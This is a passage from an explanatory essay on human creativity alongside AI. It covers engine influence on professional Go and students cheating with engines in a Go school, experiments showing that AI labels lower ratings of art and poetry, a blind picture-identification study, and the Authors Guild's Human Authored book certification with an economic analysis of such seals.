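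Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain their findings. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also gave better replies immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's recommendations. The jump in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that a sequence copied from those games would no longer count as new.

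These tests would be more persuasive in chess, where players memorise positions of the whole board. Early in a game of Go, the corners are far enough apart for players to memorise each one separately. At move 7, one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games stopped matching any game in a database of 80,000, but through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Removing the engine's first choices does not solve the problem either, because opening positions often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value and experts know many of them.

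That is a good reason not to treat a new position as proof of fresh thinking, but it is weaker evidence that players have learned nothing for the rest of the game, partly because the quality index detects improvement there poorly. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, but only 44% with 6.5. A mistake worth a single point of territory can therefore lower a player's score on the index by many points when the game is close. A player whose chance of winning has already fallen to 10% can lose at most 10 more percentage points. Many games are lopsided by their later stages, so better play there could barely raise the index.

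Shin Jin-seo's view falls between the two positions. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he says that engines have greatly improved both openings and endgames, but that the middle game still decides the result. If he is right about endgames, the improvement continues past move 60. But he agrees with tuesdaybornwhale that the most important part of the game is still the hardest part for players to learn from an engine.

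### Training by imitation

Shin Jin-seo opens the Go engine KataGo every morning and follows a blue spot that marks its top-rated move. He tries to work out why the engine chose it, and before a match he does this for most of his waking hours. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that 37.5% of his moves matched an engine's, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players it covered, according to the report Griffin reprints.

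Players can match an engine's moves without copying it, because good players often agree about the best move. In Shin and colleagues' data, 40% of moves matched KataGo's, but the games spanned seven decades, most of them before AlphaGo existed. A change in the match rate is better evidence of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that over 300 years of games, human moves gradually came to agree more with those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became publicly available.

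Players notice the copying most in the opening. Professionals used to show a personal style in the first 50 moves, and Lee was known for provocative moves that invited chaos. Many players now say that those first 50 moves are often identical to the engine's suggestions. This can be true even though Shin and colleagues found a jump in novelty, because their measure counts a game as new when its sequence over the whole board is new. Two players can get a high score by combining familiar corner patterns in an order nobody has used, even though fans have seen each pattern before.

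Players have not come to understand the engine's moves by imitating them. KataGo shows the chance of winning after each move but does not explain it, and Nam says that top players have not managed to deduce general principles from its moves. Kim Chae-young describes learning from it as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Professionals still have to choose for themselves once a game leaves the patterns they know, though many amateurs found a way to avoid doing so.

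### Engines in a Go school

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who began teaching at an online Go school in 2020, described this in a 2026 essay. In *We will happily disempower ourselves*, Collins (2026) quotes the essay at length and says it reminds him of many of his own students.

The school ran a practice league with no prizes and no effect on ratings, so the teachers did not expect cheating. But some students began to play better than the teachers could. In a few games, both players chose the engine's top moves throughout. Vazquez Nuñez now estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually.

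Several students confessed to using an engine, and Vazquez Nuñez interviewed many of them over the years. Most had intended to play normally, but they had an engine running on a second monitor and checked it when they reached a difficult or annoying position, as one might look up the answer to a puzzle. The main reasons were curiosity and laziness, though others feared looking incompetent in front of the school. Some used the engine as a filter, playing only moves that would lose fewer than a chosen number of points.

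The students told Vazquez Nuñez that they still had artistic control and were using the engine to bring out abilities they already had. This could feel true because a student who filters out any move that loses more than two points may still have several others to choose from, and nobody dictates which one to play. But the engine has already judged the moves, and that judgment is most of the skill in Go.

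Vazquez Nuñez thinks the illusion lasts because an engine's move looks natural once a player has seen it. A student who always has the answer never has to find out whether they could have thought of it. The same effect makes cheating harder to detect. Someone who suspects an opponent usually checks the game with an engine, sees why the moves are good, and concludes that a person might well have played them.

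Organisers also had reasons to ignore cheating. In 2018 the referee of an online European team championship accused a player of using an engine, voided his results and banned him from the event. His team appealed and won. Vazquez Nuñez believes organisers learned from the case that accusing someone would lose them friends and achieve nothing. Chess websites, by contrast, close thousands of accounts on statistical evidence. Cameras worked better than threats in the important online Go tournaments, where almost all cheating stopped, although a determined cheat could have evaded the cameras.

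This is one teacher's account, and its figures are estimates. Students who confess and agree to talk may differ from those who keep quiet. Vazquez Nuñez presents the essay as anecdotes, not as proof that Go players have lost control of their game. The essay repeats the argument about the first sixty moves and refers to an earlier post, apparently tuesdaybornwhale's, so the essay and the post should probably count as one source.

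Some readers replied, correctly, that Go players have always copied. When a master won with a new opening, others adopted it, mostly without understanding why it worked, and amateurs looked up joseki long before they had engines. This weakens Lee's complaint about the answer key. But a pupil could ask a master for reasons, whereas KataGo gives none. Masters also disagreed with one another, and a few pupils went on to invent the openings that the next generation copied, while a student of KataGo has no prospect of overtaking it.

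Another reader thought the right complaint about cheating in a friendly game was that it is rude and dishonest, rather than disempowering, because the opponent wanted to play a person and could have played an engine at any time. That explains well what a cheat does to an honest opponent, but it doesn't cover the games in which both students used engines throughout. Neither student had much right to complain about the other, yet the engines were playing the games and the students were entering the moves.

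"Disempowerment" may still be too strong a word for a habit that a student can drop by closing a program. The school matters to the larger argument because the students were under so little pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over decisions because those who don't will be outcompeted, but these students handed over their moves with no money or rating at stake.

### Human players and machine moves

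In his 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. KataGo's second move in the first game was one that people seldom play. Shin thought it might even have been a small mistake, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he eventually resigned (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

KataGo opened the second game with one of the long joseki that engines have introduced since 2016. Shin Jin-seo knew it and followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which point a quarter of the board was settled. Later, at move 102, he cut a large white group in the centre in two rather than connecting his stones and waiting, although the engine gave the cut a lower chance of winning. He won the fight and the game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap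 Go match*.

Shin Jin-seo also won the third game and the match. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Park Jeong-sang said that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three. Shin was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two.

Viewers of the second game saw a person under pressure make a brave decision, which is much of what they want from human Go. They also saw him reproduce about fifty moves of a pattern that came from engines. As in chess, memorised moves count as the player's own, so preferring a human player gives viewers no reason to object. Audiences can therefore keep human players employed while machines supply many of their moves. In Go, the complexity of the middle game limits how much a player can borrow, as long as organisers keep engines out of the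 room. Novelists face no such limit, because a model can draft the middle of a book as easily as the beginning.

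## Pictures and poems with and without a label: what the experiments show

Audiences for chess and Go know they are watching people. Researchers use label experiments to test whether the maker matters as much to someone looking at a picture or reading a poem.

In the simplest design, researchers show everyone the same picture, tell a randomly chosen half that a person made it and the rest that an AI did, and ask both groups to rate it. Random assignment should give the two groups similar tastes, so any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. The picture's real source doesn't matter, and in some of these experiments a machine made every work, so "human-made" here describes what participants believed about a work.

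### What a label does to a rating

Much of the early evidence dates from 2023. *Defending humankind*, by Kobe Millet and three co-authors, reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same work less, judged it less creative and felt less awe when they thought an AI had made it. One experiment used music and others used paintings, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023). The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated* describes another early study, in which every picture was AI-generated. Participants still rated the ones they thought were human-made as better and more meaningful.

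Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that telling readers that AI was used made no meaningful difference to their ratings of short stories, but lowered their ratings of emotional poems written in the first person.

The psychologist Alwin de Rooij pooled the experiments on visual art in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). He found that an AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning (26 studies) and a small negative effect on both feelings and preferences (27 studies) and judgments of basic visual qualities (six studies). Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, explains that the judgments of meaning include profundity, creativity and skill, while the visual qualities include colour and shape. The label may affect judgments of meaning most because what people think a picture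 means depends heavily on who they think made it.

The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The penalty was larger among older participants, larger online than in laboratories and galleries, and nearly absent in some settings. De Rooij warns that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working by itself, whereas real artists mostly use it as a material. That framing may provoke a stronger reaction than an ordinary AI-assisted picture would. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued works described as collaborations between an artist and an AI program less than human-made art but more than AI-made art. So an artist who admits to using AI probably loses only part of the premium.

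De Rooij's analysis covers studies published up to September 2024 and excludes writing, for which there is newer evidence. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which readers judged creative writing more harshly if they believed an AI had produced it. This bias proved very hard to reduce.

### What a label does to a price

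Of the people surveyed for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Like low ratings, these answers are stated preferences and commit people to nothing. Testing them requires observing what people do when they spend real money.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both ratings and payment among 654 American participants. They all read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown, then the first part of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style. The researchers told half the participants this and let the other half assume Brown was the author.

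The researchers stopped the story just as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text in exchange for it. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's study of computer games, a random draw set the amount required, to encourage truthful answers.

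Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, so their average rating was higher than about 39% of the ratings in the other group. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents for the ending, differing by only 0.2 cents. They were also willing to work for almost exactly the same time and had spent about as long reading.

Asked afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for a story written by a human, or had paid more because they thought this one was. Within this group, those who knew the story was written by AI rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but they offered no less for the ending. This looks like a clear case of people not acting on a preference they say they have.

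But the study is too small to establish that. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should go with a fall of about 1.3 cents in offers. Abel and Johnson could rule out only effects on payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly two to three cents, working back from their published figures, so they could easily have missed a drop of the expected size. They can exclude a big premium, because the study would probably have detected a difference if readers had valued the human story a fifth more.

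Abel and Johnson asked for offers when people were halfway through the story and presumably wanted to know how it ended. A label might have more influence on someone deciding whether to start. Participants also made their offers in private, whereas a person who buys a novel or hangs a picture may want other people to know that a human made it.

Auctions have produced similar results. In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker set out to find pictures that people could not identify as human-made or AI-made, then auction both kinds in a laboratory. They titled the resulting paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. Their later plan, also titled *Valuing AI Art* (2026), is for a larger auction of art prints and of mugs printed with haiku, in which the highest of four bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. They predicted that people would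 bid less for both products after learning that an AI had made the design, and they released a working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, in July 2026.

The quality of the works can matter more than any label. *The Creativity of AI* compared drawings commissioned from people with versions made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants rated the AI drawings as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers likewise paid more for the AI's games whether or not they saw who had designed them.

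### Why the maker might matter

Psychologists have offered several reasons why people mark down AI work, and the reasons lead to different predictions.

One explanation is effort: people tend to assume that something is better if it took longer to make, and a generator produces a picture in seconds. *Struggle Premium* takes its name from this idea. But effort cannot easily explain why the label counted against poems but not stories in Raj and colleagues' experiments, since a short story takes at least as much work as a short poem. The poems it counted against had a speaker who described feelings. If readers want those feelings to belong to someone, a program's poem will disappoint them however long it took to write.

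Other evidence also supports this second explanation, that people want a mind behind the work. In the study that The Decoder describes, participants were more likely to believe there was a story behind a picture if they thought a person had made it, and this made them enjoy looking at it more. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the label lowered ratings of the story's authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere the most. When participants who valued human writing more gave their reasons, 81.1% said it was more meaningful, 63.9% cited writers' livelihoods, and 32.5% cited ethical or environmental objections to AI.

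People do not necessarily like a picture more when they are told that a human user did more to make it. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2025) compared pictures from a standard AI system and a personalised one. People gave the user of the personalised system more credit for the achievement and were more willing to call that user the author, but they did not like the picture more or become more willing to call it true art. If admiration for an achievement were the whole explanation, more credit should have brought more enjoyment.

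People may also value authenticity, meaning a real connection to a particular maker, as collectors do with Kennedy's golf clubs. This may be why Abel and Johnson found a penalty for a short story when Raj and colleagues did not. Abel and Johnson's readers had just learned about Jason Brown's life and work, so the news about the AI meant losing a connection to a specific author as well as to a human one. An experiment that compared a story credited to Brown, an unnamed person or an AI could separate the two effects.

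Many people believe that creativity sets humans apart. Millet and his co-authors proposed that such people belittle AI art to protect that belief, an explanation based on identity threat. The best evidence is their third experiment, which used two AI-generated paintings. PsyPost reports that only participants who held the belief strongly felt less awe at the painting with the AI label. Abel and Johnson found a similar division, since participants who said they valued human and AI writing equally rated the story about the same under either label.

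These results don't show that anyone felt threatened. People who think that only humans can create will conclude that nobody meant anything by a machine's painting, and they can do so without feeling threatened. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how threatened people feel without changing what they believe about machines. The difference matters in practice because the feeling of threat may fade as AI becomes familiar, while the wish for a mind behind the work may not.

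It is also uncertain whether people mark AI work down or mark human work up, and they could easily do both. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of advertising text, argues that they mark human work up, as does *Struggle Premium*. The answer affects who has a reason to label pictures, since most pictures online have no label. Artists gain by proving they made a picture if a human label raises it above an unlabelled one, and people who use generators gain by not disclosing it if an AI label lowers a picture below an unlabelled one.

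### Poems by Shakespeare and ChatGPT

In all these experiments, at least some people are told who the maker was. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a poetry experiment that tested judgments both with and without that information. They asked 696 people to rate ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and meaning, using seven-point scales. Five of the poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. ChatGPT 3.5 had generated the other five in the styles of five other poets.

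One group of participants read that a named poet had written each poem, and another group read that an AI program had. The remaining 230 read nothing about the author and, after rating each poem, guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyses the data, with the following results.

Participants guessed correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They thought 61% of the AI poems were by humans, but only 55% of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, with an average of 5.30 out of 7, against 4.18 for the human poems.

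In the other two groups, participants who read that known poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than participants who read that an AI had. Part of that difference may come from respect for famous names rather than for human authorship. It is still smaller than the AI poems' 1.12-point lead in the blind group. If the two effects add up, these AI poems would have stayed about 0.3 points ahead even with the correct author on every poem. In the study of advertising text, people similarly rated text by ChatGPT-4 above text by professional writers, and the gap shrank but did not reverse when they learned the source.

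ChatGPT outperformed Shakespeare with these readers in the limited sense that they gave its poems higher blind ratings. Those ratings are little evidence of what critics or later poets would think. Chaucer and Eliot are hard to enjoy on a quick first reading, and a ChatGPT imitation may be much easier.

For each extra point a participant gave a poem, the chance that they would guess it was human-written rose by 11.5 percentage points, whether the poem was by AI or a person. Readers behaved as if a good poem must be by a person, although the poems they rated highly in this set were more often by AI.

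Pictures can produce the same contradiction. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024), Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto showed 40 images to 201 people, who could not reliably tell which ones an AI had made. Even the most empathic participants did no better than chance. On average, people liked the AI images more than the human ones, but they gave lower ratings to the images they believed were AI-made.

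### Fifty pictures and eleven thousand judges

In the largest blind test of this kind, Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog Astral Codex Ten in the autumn of 2024 and asked readers to tell the human work from the AI work. The 24 human-made pictures were admired works, ranging from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and Alexander excluded submissions with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The line between human-made and AI-made is less sharp than it sounds, because a person had prompted the image generator for each AI picture and thought the result worth submitting.

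The test had 11,123 respondents. Their median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Respondents mistook 42% of the AI-made pictures for human work and correctly identified 63% of the human-made ones.

At the end, Alexander asked respondents for their favourite picture. Chen and colleagues examined the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source. They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other respondents judged the same pictures.

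Simply comparing favourites with all the other pictures would be a mistake, because some pictures look human to nearly everyone. If those pictures were also popular, people would answer "human" more often for their favourites even if liking a picture had no effect on their answer. Popular pictures can also look more like AI. In *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, van Hees et al. (2023) showed people 50 pairs of pictures, each with one human work and one AI work. In the pairs where more people preferred the AI picture, it was easier to identify as AI. Respondents differ too, since some suspect AI everywhere.

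Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by fitting this equation, where *i* is a respondent and *j* is a picture:

judged human(*i*, *j*) = β × favourite(*i*, *j*) + person(*i*) + picture(*j*) + error(*i*, *j*)

The person term measures how readily a respondent answers "human" in general, and the picture term measures how human a picture looks to everyone. A respondent who calls 62% of the pictures human is ten points above the average of 52%. Riverside Cafe, an AI-made picture and the most popular favourite, looked human to 67% of the people who did not choose it as their favourite, so the two terms together predict a 77% chance that this respondent will call it human. The coefficient β is the further increase in the chance of answering "human" when the picture is the respondent's favourite.

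The effect was 22.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 22.9), and it was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4). It made people about 21 points better at judging human-made favourites and about 21 points worse at judging AI-made ones.

The effect was positive for all 50 pictures, including those that fooled almost nobody. For example, 22% of the people who loved the AI-made Ancient Gate thought it was human work, compared with 9% of other respondents. Someone who likes classical painting might call all classical paintings human, so Chen and colleagues also compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human. The difference was still 19 to 20 points. Among people who had seen none of the pictures before, the difference was 22.6 points, so recognising famous works doesn't explain it either.

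Knowledge of art helped people score better but did not weaken this tendency. Respondents who described art as their job or greatest passion got 66.9% right, and their favourites still received 22.8 extra points. People who looked for small errors, the usual advice for spotting AI images, showed the tendency as strongly as people who said they took good or creative art to be human.

### People who dislike AI art

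Respondents also rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5. The table gives the figures Chen and colleagues report for each group.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Of these, believed it human-made | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| AI-made share of all favourites believed human-made | 43% | 49% | 49% | 54% | 53% |

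Respondents most hostile to AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, against 60% among the most favourable. Choosing at random would have given 52%, the share of pictures that were AI-made, so the most hostile group avoided AI art only slightly better than chance. Yet they were better than any other opinion group at judging which pictures were AI-made, with a score of 63.9%.

Four in five of the hostile respondents who chose an AI-made favourite thought a person had made it. This was partly because the AI pictures they chose looked more human to other respondents too. Of those other respondents, 54% took the pictures for human work, compared with 38% for the AI-made favourites of the most favourable group. But when Chen and colleagues compared people with the same favourite, the most hostile were still 8.9 percentage points more likely than the most favourable to think a person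 had made it.

These results don't make the hostile respondents hypocrites, because someone can dislike AI art as a whole and still love one exceptional picture, and most of them did not know they had chosen an AI picture. Alexander also asked for opinions after the test, so some respondents may have formed theirs on the spot, having just seen 50 pictures, some of them obviously AI-made.

### Whether belief drives liking or liking drives belief

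Chen and colleagues cannot tell from this test whether suspecting that a human made a picture leads people to enjoy it more, or whether being moved by a picture leads them to conclude that somebody must have meant something by it. They call the second possibility the "beauty-is-human" inference.

The equation controls for whatever is constant about a respondent or a picture, but not for one respondent's particular reaction to one picture. If somebody sees loneliness in Riverside Cafe, that impression could make the picture both a favourite and seemingly human-made, without either judgment causing the other. Respondents may also just want their answers to be consistent with each other.

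The order of the questions doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander's readers named a favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so they could have chosen from those they had already called human. Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem before guessing its author, and their ratings were still connected to their guesses, but they may have begun to suspect who the author was while reading. In an earlier experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues, 65 people judged the source of 60 images and rated their attractiveness in a random order, and the order made no difference.

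Label experiments establish that belief can affect liking, because the researchers control the belief. The size of the effect is suggestive, as naming a poet added 0.81 points to a poem's rating, almost the same as the 0.89-point gap between the poems that Porter and Machery's blind readers took for human and those they took for AI. Belief also seems to matter more to people who care more about whether a person made the work, since the 22-point difference was 24.8 points among the respondents most hostile to AI art and 16.6 among the most favourable.

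But 16.6 points is still a lot for people who think highly of AI art and have no obvious reason to prefer a human maker. It suggests that liking a work also makes people more likely to believe a human made it. A few respondents came close to saying this when they explained their answers. When they mentioned qualities such as beauty, soul or emotion, they had answered "human" 80% of the time for pictures, and 90% of the time for poems in another of Porter and Machery's studies. Few people gave such reasons, though, and for pictures these words appeared in only 1.7% of explanations.

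Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether enjoying a picture leads people to believe a human made it, or whether the belief comes first. Psychologists have found that a good mood makes people more satisfied with life, unless something draws their attention to the cause of the mood. If people treat their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a human made it, pointing out another source of that enjoyment should make them less inclined to say a human made the picture. If the belief comes first, pointing out the other source should change little.

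The answer would matter to artists. If liking a picture leads people to believe a human made it, then as generators make more pleasing pictures, those pictures will also seem more human, and people who want human art will find it harder to avoid them by instinct.

### Blog readers, selected pictures and free choices

Alexander's respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI art. They probably know more about AI than most people, so neither their 60% score nor the share of hostile respondents whose favourite was AI-made (47%) is a good estimate for the public. The link between liking a work and believing a human made it seems to depend less on who took part. It appeared among respondents who barely knew AI art (21.8 points), those who barely knew human art (20.0 points), and the poetry readers, whom Porter and Machery recruited separately. Only the 63 people who called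 AI art their job or greatest passion showed a much weaker link, at 7.4 points. The group is small, but its result may mean that people with long experience of generators learn to distrust their own enjoyment.

The pictures were also deliberately hard to classify, with the obvious AI failures removed. Someone scrolling through social media sees plenty of AI images with garbled text and plastic-looking skin, and would probably score above 60% there. But the AI work that competes with artists for buyers has also been selected, because people keep the best of many attempts and audiences share what they like. For that work, a test without the failures may be more realistic.

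The most serious objection is that nobody in Alexander's test bought anything. Choosing a favourite from 50 free pictures takes a moment, and Chen and colleagues treat any effect on markets as a hypothesis. Experiments with real money do little to answer the objection, since most have not found that people pay more for work by a human. A difference in ratings is well established, at least for pictures and some kinds of writing, but studies so far have not established a difference in spending, though they could have missed a small one.

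### Who gets the benefit of the premium

If buyers do pay a premium for human-made work, the experiments imply that they would pay it for any work they believe is human-made, because changing only the label changes how much people value the same picture. The premium would therefore protect human artists only as far as buyers' beliefs are accurate.

Without labels, people are not very accurate at telling whether a picture was made by a person or by AI. The respondents most hostile to AI art ought to be the safest customers for human artists. But if each of them had bought their favourite picture only if they believed a person had made it, 43% of those sales would have been of AI-made pictures, by Chen and colleagues' figures.

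Human artists can also lose the premium on their own work when people mistake it for AI output. Only 16% of respondents thought that Giant Ship, a human-made digital picture, was by a person, so most of this audience would have applied the AI penalty to it. The AI-made Paris Scene, which 84% took for human work, would have received the premium.

Correct information about who or what made a work can change people's opinion of it even after they have formed a first impression. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing its source, then lowered their opinion when they learned that an AI had made it. But the information has to come from outside the work, since even the respondents who called themselves art experts misjudged a third of the pictures. A buyer may get it from an artist they know, a dealer, or a seal on a book's cover, if whoever awards the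 seal can find out who wrote the text.

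## Books certified as written by people

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for American writers, launched Human Authored, a seal its members could put on books they had written themselves. On 3 March 2026 the Guild opened the scheme to the author of any book published in the United States, as Somers (2026) reported in *Authors Guild Officially Launches Human Authored Certification Program*. The seal is free for members and costs other authors $10 a title.

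### How the Guild awards the mark

Authors who are not Guild members must first prove their identity to Veriff, an outside verification company. Members skip this step because the Guild verified them when they joined. The author then enters the book's details and signs a licence agreement declaring that one or more people wrote the text. If a book has several authors, each must sign. The Guild then issues the seal, a human silhouette inside a ring of words, with a registration number that anyone can look up in a database. Authors need special permission to register more than ten titles a year.

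The Authors Guild does not check manuscripts or use an AI detector. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild knows of no truly reliable way to test a text for AI-generated material. It relies on the law instead. Its seal is a trademark, so anyone who uses it without a licence infringes the Guild's rights. An author who licenses the seal for an AI-written book also breaks a contract and may be defrauding customers. The Guild looks for misuse and asks readers and authors to report it. It can then order the seller to stop, ask shops to remove the book, or sue.

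The Guild allows only a very small amount of AI-generated text. Authors may use AI to do research, correct spelling and grammar, compile the index, and suggest a title, but not to rewrite whole sentences.

### Other schemes and their uptake

Britain's Society of Authors launched its own Human Authored mark in March 2026, in partnership with the Authors Guild. Authors sign a declaration, and readers can search a database of registered books, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The mark is free but so far available only to the society's members.

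Books By People, a British start-up, works with publishers rather than individual authors. It reviews accounts of how a book was written, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". At the launch, co-founder Esme Dennys said the company had rejected automated AI detection as too easy to fool and too prone to error, according to Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025). A year later, Últimas Noticias' *Books by People* reported that the company analyses manuscripts with its own software and that its staff examine early drafts and research materials. The French self-publishing company Librinova runs each book through a detector, then has an auditor check the book and interview the author.

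All these schemes are small. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Guild, its chief executive Mary Rasenberger said in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). By October the total was about 6,500, according to The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?*, an AFP report from the Frankfurt Book Fair. The Guild certified roughly 360 titles a month while the scheme was for members only, and about 210 a month after opening it to non-members. Some of the slowdown is probably because members registered their older books early on, but opening the scheme did not reveal a large unmet demand among authors.

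The British society had registered more than 2,000 books by over 1,400 authors after almost six months, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026). Librinova has certified about 200. Books By People has signed up five independent publishers, but it isn't clear whether any book carries its stamp yet. Publishers Weekly expected the first stamped book in November 2025, but Últimas Noticias reported in October 2026 that the company still hoped to have one by the end of the year.

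### What a seal could do to prices

A reader who finishes a novel can judge its quality but still doesn't know whether a person wrote it. Buyers who care about authorship must therefore decide how much to pay for an unlabelled book by guessing how likely it is that a person wrote it.

In a hypothetical market, a reader would pay $15 for a novel by a person and $5 for one by an AI. If people wrote 40% of the novels on sale and the reader can't tell which ones, the reader will pay 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = $9 for any novel. An author who needs $12 a copy to make a living will leave the market.

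Each time a human author leaves the market, the remaining books are less likely to be human-written, so readers will pay less for them. Suppose the market has 100 novels, 40 of them by people, and 20 of those authors need a price of $12 while the other 20 need $8. When the 20 who need $12 leave, only 20 of the remaining 80 novels are human-written, and the price falls to $7.50. The other 20 authors then leave too, and readers who would have paid $15 for a human-written novel can buy only AI novels.

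Economists use the term "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car, for a market where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI products whose accuracy users can't judge in advance, and argues that even a simple badge can help if it reliably identifies the bad ones.

Authors may also stay in business by using AI themselves. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators on a platform that doesn't require them to disclose AI use. When the quality of AI work is middling, creators whose audiences care most about authenticity keep working without it. Once the quality is high enough, the savings outweigh the risk of an AI label, and every creator in the model switches to AI.

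A reliable seal could prevent both outcomes. If nine in ten sealed novels are by people, the reader will pay 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = $14 for one, and the author who needs $12 can continue. If only seven in ten are, the price is exactly $12. With a less reliable seal, the price falls below $12 and this author can't keep writing.

The share of sealed books that are human-made depends on which books are submitted as well as on how accurate the checks are. Suppose a certifier passes 90% of human-made novels and mistakenly passes 10% of AI ones. If all 100 novels in the original market are submitted, it will seal 36 human-made novels and six AI ones, which supports a price of about $13.60. But if only ten of the 100 are human-made, it will seal nine of each kind and the price will drop to $10. A flood of AI submissions can therefore ruin a seal even if the checks are as accurate as before. Identity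 checks and limits on registrations help by discouraging these submissions.

The benefit also depends on how much more readers will pay for human work, and most experiments with real money have found no difference. If a reader would pay $15 for a human-made novel and $14 for an AI one, the unlabelled price would be $14.40 and even a perfect seal would add only 60 cents. Readers also know some authors already and trust certain publishers and reviewers, so a seal should matter most to new and self-published writers. Librinova's co-founder, Charlotte Allibert, says authors, especially self-published ones, increasingly fear being suspected of using AI.

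### AI-generated books in online shops

Amazon added about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. All the titles the Authors Guild has ever certified equal about 2% of a single month's releases in late 2025.

The best estimate comes from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a working paper by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) that has not been peer-reviewed. They used AI detection and found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. A hypothetical market in which people wrote 40% of the books is therefore not far-fetched for new releases, though many of the books containing AI text may be only partly machine-written.

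Reimers and Waldfogel measured the quality of books by how much people used them, and found that average quality fell as AI books multiplied. Most of the difference came from which authors used AI, so AI may not have made a given author's books much worse. The surge also increased the number of books of modest quality, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, by 7% in 2025.

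This result counts against the view that AI books simply cheat readers. But it comes from a model of readers' choices, which can't distinguish readers who enjoy an AI novel without knowing what it is from those who know and don't mind. The estimate would overstate the benefit if many readers would have rejected those books had they known AI wrote them.

Amazon requires people who sell books through it to disclose AI use but, according to Rasenberger, refuses to publish their answers. Publishing them would help human authors only if readers or Amazon acted on them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes this point about YouTube, which requires labels on some AI content but doesn't reduce that content's reach or eligibility to earn money.

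### Evidence that readers care

*Dream machine* (2026) cites a survey in which 76% of consumers said it is important to know whether content is human-made. Like the survey answers about paying more for human-made work, this is only a stated preference.

Some other survey evidence concerns authors, not readers. In a Society of Authors poll, 82% of author members were interested in a Human Authored certificate, according to Qazinform's *UK writers introduce ‘Human Authored’ label*. Authors may want one because they expect readers to value it, or because they want to take a public stand against AI.

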